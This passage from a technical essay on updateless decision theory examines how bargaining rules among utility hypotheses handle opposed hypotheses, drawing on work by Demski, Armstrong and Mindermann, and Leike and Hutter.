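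Lexicographic versions of the two bargaining solutions also break the tie. The agent first maximizes the smallest gain, or the smallest fraction, then maximizes the second smallest among the policies that remain, and so on. Haruo Imai gave axioms for a lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 1983. For hypotheses that cannot gain, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the agent has to leave them out, as in the first repair. Bogomolnaia and colleagues use the same device for a rule that equalizes fractions among attracted people and gives repulsed people zero.

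In the blocked swap, the agent keeps a seventh of rainbow-world for rainbows under the lexicographic egalitarian solution, and the rainbow and puppy hypotheses each gain about 64. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky version, it keeps a tenth. The rainbow hypothesis then gains 60 and the puppy hypothesis 72, which is 60% of their largest admissible gains of 100 and 120.

The two differ more in the nearly opposed case. Among admissible policies, the largest gains are ε under each moon hypothesis and 1 under the garden hypothesis. Let t be the fraction of its largest gain that every hypothesis receives. A gain of tε under each moon hypothesis takes 2t units of telescopes in total. That leaves 1 − 2t for gardens, so t = 1 − 2t and gardens get a third, as with the Nash product.

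If the agent instead compares gains with the most each hypothesis could gain under any policy, admissible or not, the share for gardens falls to ε/(2 + 2ε), or about 0.05% for ε = 0.001. The share is this small because the agent now compares the moon hypotheses' tiny gains with what they would gain from winning the whole dispute.

The egalitarian solution also gives gardens a share of about 0.05%. It requires all three gains to equal ε/(2 + ε), so the agent spends nearly everything on telescopes to bring the moon hypotheses up to that tiny level. At ε = 0, the lexicographic version spends everything on gardens instead. Switching to the egalitarian solution therefore makes the jump much worse and also makes the result depend on units.

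### The repairs compared

The table uses a slack of 0.1, and equal probabilities except where the result depends on them. The versions with slack and the combination of worst outcomes with a BATNA minimum directly modify Demski's formula. The others have precedents in the literature on bargaining and fair division.

| Repair | Makes the blocked swap? | Share for gardens at ε = 0.001 | Keeps | Gives up |
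|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product over hypotheses that can gain | Yes | 33% | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality, independence from units | Continuity |
| Probabilities as exponents, alone | No | The garden hypothesis's probability | Guarantee, independence from units | Pareto-optimality |
| Both of the above | Yes | The garden hypothesis's probability | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality, independence from units | Continuity, but the jump is small if the pair is improbable |
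| Another policy as BATNA | No | Depends on the policy | Independence from units | The updateful guarantee, Pareto-optimality |
| Slack, with losses up to δ allowed | Yes | 100% | Pareto-optimality, continuity | Part of the guarantee, independence from units |
| Slack, with no losses allowed | Yes | 100% | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality | Independence from units |
| Gains from worst outcomes, with no losses allowed | Yes, unless the BATNA is already the worst outcome for one of the pair | 100% | Guarantee, independence from units | Independence from terrible options |
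| Expected utility, with no losses allowed | Yes | 100% | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality, honest prior | Independence from units, a share of the gains for each hypothesis |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | 33% | Guarantee, independence from units | Pareto-optimality |
| Egalitarian or worst-case gain | No | 0.05% | Guarantee | Pareto-optimality, independence from units |
| Lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | 33% | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality, independence from units | Continuity |
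| Lexicographic egalitarian | Yes | 0.05% | Guarantee, Pareto-optimality | Continuity, independence from units |

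## When every hypothesis has an opposite

The repairs that protect every hypothesis all need a change of policy that helps at least one hypothesis and harms none. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski describes an extreme case in which no such change exists. Suppose that the agent's set of hypotheses is so broad that it contains an exact opposite for each one. The proof that every policy is then Pareto-optimal takes two lines:

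1. Any change of policy that helps a hypothesis harms its opposite.
2. Every hypothesis has an opposite, so no change can help one hypothesis without harming another, and no Pareto improvement exists.

For example, we could add two more nosy hypotheses to the blocked swap. Under one, rainbows are exactly as bad as they are good under the rainbow hypothesis. Under the other, puppies are exactly as bad as they are good under the puppy hypothesis. If the figures for each policy otherwise stay the same, the swap still gains 50 and 90 under the original two hypotheses, but it also loses 50 and 90 under their opposites.

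The only admissible policies left are the BATNA and any policies that tie with it under every hypothesis, so the repairs have nothing to choose between. Even allowing small losses does not help if the two members of each pair use the same units and count equally. With slack δ, a pair with gains g and −g contributes

(δ + g)(δ − g) = δ² − g²

to the product, which is largest when g is zero. The agent stays with the BATNA.

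The updateful policy still learns values from evidence, so this outcome is not a disaster, but the agent loses every benefit that updateless choice was supposed to add. It refuses to pay Omega, because an expected gain of $4,950 counts as a loss under the hypothesis that money is bad. Pareto-optimality also no longer rules out bad policies, since even the policy that is worst by people's true values is Pareto-optimal. Demski concludes that this case seems to need a different notion of optimality.

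### Where opposites come from

Demski says that the extreme case will commonly arise with machine learning techniques, but does not explain why. One likely reason is that the models engineers use come in opposite pairs. A simple reward model scores an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a learned weight. Reversing the sign of every weight produces the opposite model, and a prior centred on zero gives both models the same probability. A neural network whose last layer is a weighted sum has the same property. Designers who treat every model of this kind as a hypothesis therefore include the opposite of each one.

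Data can make a hypothesis far more probable than its opposite. Suppose people choose between pairs of outcomes, and one model gives each of their choices a probability of 0.9. Its opposite gives each choice a probability of 0.1, so ten choices favour the first model by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one. But the opposite's probability never reaches zero, and Pareto-optimality does not depend on how improbable a hypothesis is. Demski's claim is therefore plausible if the bargain includes every model, but much less plausible if designers remove the models that their data have all but ruled out.

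This calculation assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour, rationally or not. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because the planner might ignore its input and always produce the observed behaviour.

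One alternative explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to the negative of that function. Combining −p with −R reverses the sign twice, so it predicts the same behaviour as p with R. If p with R describes someone who loves puppies and pursues them sensibly, −p with −R describes someone who hates puppies and reliably does what is worst by their own values.

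The usual remedy is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the two explanations have comparable complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language that can express such operations briefly, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes one symbol and every other explanation takes millions. In an appendix, they argue that counting running time as well as length would not solve the problem.

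Explanations of comparable complexity can still have very different probabilities. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to one. The theorem limits the difference to some constant but does not determine how large the difference is or which explanation is simpler, so it gives no reason to expect exactly even odds. But a ten-bit difference would probably reflect a quirk of the programming language rather than anything about people.

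The two explanations of a person's behaviour make the same predictions, but they imply opposite instructions for a machine that is meant to help that person. One might object that two cancelling reversals could also be added to any theory in physics, and nobody thinks that this discredits Occam's razor. But a physicist can use either version, because a physicist needs only the predictions, and these are the same.

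A stronger objection applies to a different part of the paper, where Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than certain absurd ones, such as the explanation that people want nothing and act as they do regardless. Their arguments are mostly qualitative, and they state the conclusion as a conjecture, so the sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. But even if it is, its exact opposite would be only slightly longer.

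The result matters for bargaining because it can put even local hypotheses in conflict. Two local hypotheses with opposite utilities don't conflict if the machine can find out which one is correct. But if they predict the same observations and differ only about what is good, any policy has the same chance of producing each outcome under both. The policy's expected utility under one hypothesis is then the negative of its expected utility under the other, even though neither hypothesis is nosy.

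If utilities under a hypothesis and its opposite both run from 0 to 1, a policy that scores v under one scores 1 − v under the other. Every policy, including any compromise, therefore scores at least half the range below the best possible under one or both of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem with the same bound for agents that know nothing about the reward function.

### What can tell opposites apart

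Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They do not claim that machines can never learn human values.

One of their appendices considers evidence from inside the decision-maker. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases. But reading her procedure this way requires knowing what its parts refer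 to, which is much harder with a brain than with a short program whose variables have descriptive names.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but noted that this does not rule out the reversed explanation. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Either assumption gives a reason to prefer the true reward function to its negative.

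They tested the approach on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that approximated the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed this benefit. The experiment is discouraging for anyone who wants to infer biases in detail. Choosing between a reward function and its negative is much easier, and the added assumptions mostly settle that choice.

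More recent theory also rules out opposites by assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. One version assumes that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. Someone who settles on the best choice under R would keep falling short under −R, unless all choices were equally good, so the assumption rules out −R.

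In the simplest setting, a predictor that assigns all the reward to the person's latest choice then does almost as well as the person. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning the sizes of the rewards from such a person, and a bargaining agent needs those sizes to calculate the Nash product. The researchers do obtain a guarantee about sizes under a stronger assumption, in which the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the truth and a fixed formula gives better options a higher probability of being chosen.

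In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) distinguishes an optimistic scenario from a pessimistic one. In the optimistic scenario, designers label a few examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational", and the machine can then make proper use of everything people have written about their values. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that a few labels are not enough. For instance, he has argued that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, is formally very close to a matter of taste.

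The assumption of weak rationality is probably enough to deal with exact opposites, even in the pessimistic scenario. It makes it very unlikely that people pursue the reverse of everything they want, but they may still be mistaken about particular things. The remaining hypotheses might score an outcome as a + b and a − b, where a covers what people clearly want and b covers the doubtful part. Any change that raises a and leaves b unchanged helps both, so these hypotheses are not exact opposites.

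Sammy Martin suggested in a comment that a machine could compare what people do with what they approve of, since biases often differ between the two. The comparison might expose a particular bias, but it cannot replace the assumption of weak rationality, because someone who always acted against their own values might also approve of the wrong things.

### Broad priors without opposites

Every policy can be Pareto-optimal even if no hypothesis has an opposite. The best-known result of this kind concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward averaged over all computable environments. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Marcus Hutter proved that agents of this type are Pareto-optimal and called Pareto-optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions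 of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal if the set of environments includes all the computable ones.

Leike and Hutter assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and discounting that keeps the total reward finite. Suppose some policy π′ were a Pareto improvement on policy π. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter then construct a "buddy environment" for π, which reproduces that history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. Policy π does better than π′ in this environment, so π′ is not a Pareto improvement.

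A buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller sets of environments. The 2015 proof covered only deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem without that restriction. The more general version matters for bargaining, where policies can be lotteries.

Lizard World can be a buddy environment for the updateful policy. If the lizards give an agent the maximum possible reward for behaving exactly as an updateful agent would, and nothing otherwise, no other benefit in Lizard World can make up for deviating from that policy. A Geometric UDT agent then stays at the BATNA even if it has no doubts about its values.

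The theorem treats each environment as a separate party, but a bargaining agent does not have to. If it averages over environments within each utility hypothesis, as it probably should for coin flips, a buddy environment counts only in proportion to its probability. The agent cannot also average over utility hypotheses without giving up the protection that bargaining was meant to provide, so a broad set of utility hypotheses is more damaging than a broad prior over environments.

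Leike and Hutter also review some replacements for Pareto-optimality, but neither of the two described here gives a bargaining agent a neutral substitute. One is to maximize a weighted average over environments, but the result depends heavily on the weights. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to an environment where the agent never receives another reward if it departs from some chosen policy. An agent with this prior follows the chosen policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so. The other replacement requires the agent's performance to approach the best possible in the long run, on average. The known way to achieve this takes so much exploration that the agent will sometimes do things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

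### Cancelling opposites by averaging

An agent that averages over utility hypotheses can still make choices when every hypothesis has an opposite, unless each hypothesis is exactly as probable as its opposite. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 0.30 and its opposite 0.20, while the puppy hypothesis has 0.26 and its opposite 0.24. Each pair partly cancels, leaving rainbows with an effective weight of 0.10 and puppies with 0.02.

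| Policy (swap case) | Average using 0.30 and 0.26, without opposites | Average using 0.10 and 0.02, after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 53.4 | 11.8 |
| Always make rainbows | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| Always make puppies | 70.2 | 5.4 |
| Swap | 91.8 | 18.6 |

Adding the opposite hypotheses stops the agent from making the swap. It always makes rainbows instead, and utility under the puppy hypothesis is zero. Because opposites cancel, each hypothesis now counts only by how much more probable it is than its opposite, which turns a slight preference for rainbows into odds of five to one. These margins may be the least reliable numbers in the prior.

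If each hypothesis and its opposite are equally probable, every policy has the same average utility and the agent has no basis for choosing. Leike and Hutter mention "symmetric" priors over environments, under which an agent that acts at random scores one half. An agent that sees its rewards can still do well with such a prior. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each time and the other gives nothing, at even odds, and the agent has ten presses. If it sees the rewards, it can switch buttons when the first press gives nothing, so its expected total is 9.5. If it never sees them, its expected total is 5 whatever it does. A machine that is unsure of human values is like the agent that never sees its rewards, unless something in its observations distinguishes a hypothesis from its opposite.

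Demski was discussing this kind of cancellation when he partly conceded that anti-lizards could offset the lizards. Whether they do so for an averaging agent depends on the probabilities. However probable anti-lizards are, they don't help a Geometric UDT agent that treats the two kinds of world as separate hypotheses, because departing from the updateful policy still causes a loss in Lizard World.

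### Dropping opposed pairs

A bargaining agent could imitate cancellation by removing pairs of opposed hypotheses, which is enough to unblock the original swap. But if every hypothesis has an opposite, this leaves no hypotheses to bargain between.

Removing opposite pairs can do serious harm even when some hypotheses remain. Either hypothesis in a removed pair may be correct, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the updateful policy under either one. If the moon hypotheses have a probability of one quarter each, there is an even chance that the agent has removed people's true values. The rule is especially perverse when one hypothesis in a pair is much more probable than the other. It would remove a hypothesis with a probability of 0.6 because of an opposite with a probability of one in a million.

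It would be more sensible to subtract the smaller probability in each pair from the larger. The agent could then bargain among the likelier members, using the differences as exponents. It would not need a common scale for rainbows and puppies, because two exact opposites share a natural scale, on which the best outcome under one is the worst under the other. With the probabilities in the table, the agent makes the swap but keeps a third of rainbow-world for rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis gains about 83 and the puppy hypothesis gains 30, whereas averaging would have left puppies with nothing. The two opposite hypotheses lose the same amounts.

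Real hypotheses will rarely be exact opposites, so the agent also needs a threshold for "nearly opposed". Its choices can jump at that threshold, as they did at ε = 0 in the example with gardens and telescopes.

It is also ambiguous which hypotheses to pair. Suppose a blue moon is better under one hypothesis with a probability of 0.2, and a bare moon is better under two others with probabilities of 0.1 each, for slightly different reasons. If the agent removes the blue-moon hypothesis along with one of its near-opposites, the other remains unopposed and the agent leaves the moon bare everywhere, even though the prior gives equal support to painting it. Subtracting probabilities avoids this only if the agent first recognizes that the two bare-moon hypotheses should be counted together.

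### Winning coalitions

Demski suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses designed to include human values with very high probability. *Geometric UDT* does not explain how to choose the coalition.

If opposites are equally probable, a coalition with no opposed pairs has at most half of the total probability, not counting hypotheses that are indifferent between all policies. The remaining hypotheses can be divided into pairs of opposites. The coalition contains at most one member of each pair, and each member has half of its pair's probability. The designers would therefore be leaving out human values at least half the time.

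A coalition can have more than half of the total probability if it includes both hypotheses from some pairs. Suppose the two moon hypotheses have a combined probability of 0.8, and the rainbow and puppy hypotheses and their opposites share the other 0.2. A coalition of both moon hypotheses, rainbows and puppies has a probability of 0.9. It can make the swap as long as it leaves the moon unchanged and uses a repaired Nash product. In general, the coalition's probability is 1 minus half the combined probability of the pairs from which it includes only one hypothesis.

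But the figure of 0.9 is misleading, because most of it comes from the moon hypotheses, which the swap doesn't affect. If people's true values are about rainbows or puppies, the coalition still has only an even chance of including them. The swap is as likely to do harm as good, and its expected gain under the whole prior is zero.

The proposal therefore needs a prior, or evidence, that makes one hypothesis in each opposed pair more probable than the other. If the likelier one is r times as probable, the most probable coalition without an opposed pair has a probability of r/(r + 1), which is 90% for odds of nine to one and 99% for odds of 99 to one. The assumption that people are at least weakly rational could justify odds like these. Even with opposites excluded, Lizard World or a circle of conflicting hypotheses could still make a bargain impossible.

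Someone has to decide which hypotheses belong in the coalition. If designers always chose the likelier member of each pair, they would include a blue-moon hypothesis with a probability of 0.251 and exclude a bare-moon hypothesis with 0.249, and the machine would paint the moon everywhere. It would be better to exclude a hypothesis only when its opposite is much more probable, though the designers would have to choose the cut-off. Like a ban on nosy hypotheses, choosing a coalition in advance may exclude human values, but it is milder because the excluded hypotheses keep their probabilities and still influence the BATNA.

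It is also unclear what the agent should guarantee to the hypotheses outside the coalition. If it guarantees all of them their BATNA utilities, the members' opposites can again block every improvement. It could instead limit how much any outsider loses, but when an outsider is a member's exact opposite, this also limits how much the member gains. In the swap case, utilities range from 0 to 250 for rainbows and from 0 to 270 for puppies. If no outsider may lose more than a tenth of its range, the gains cannot exceed 25 for rainbows and 27 for puppies, compared with 50 and 90 for the full swap. Protecting an outsider limits the members' gains less when its utility function doesn't conflict with theirs, and the agent then has no good reason to deny it the full guarantee.

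Using evidence to choose the coalition can improve the choice, but it partly gives up updatelessness. Evidence the designers already have is not a problem, because they can build it into the prior. But suppose the machine chooses its coalition after it starts up, keeping only hypotheses that are probable given what it has observed. In puppy-world, the coalition contains only the puppy hypothesis, and in rainbow-world only the rainbow hypothesis. The machine then follows the evidence in both worlds and loses the gains of 50 and 90 from the swap. Before the observation, a rule that prevented this would have had higher expected utility under both hypotheses.

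One compromise is for the machine to use only the evidence that separates a hypothesis from its opposite. In both worlds, it could learn that people are at least weakly rational and exclude the hypotheses on which rainbows or puppies are bad, while ignoring evidence about whether people value rainbows or puppies. The coalition would then be the same in both worlds, and the swap could go ahead. But the machine would need a way to tell the two kinds of evidence apart, and Demski does not offer one. Anyone who could influence the evidence about human rationality could also change the coalition, much as a driver can exploit an open-minded Alice in the game of Chicken.
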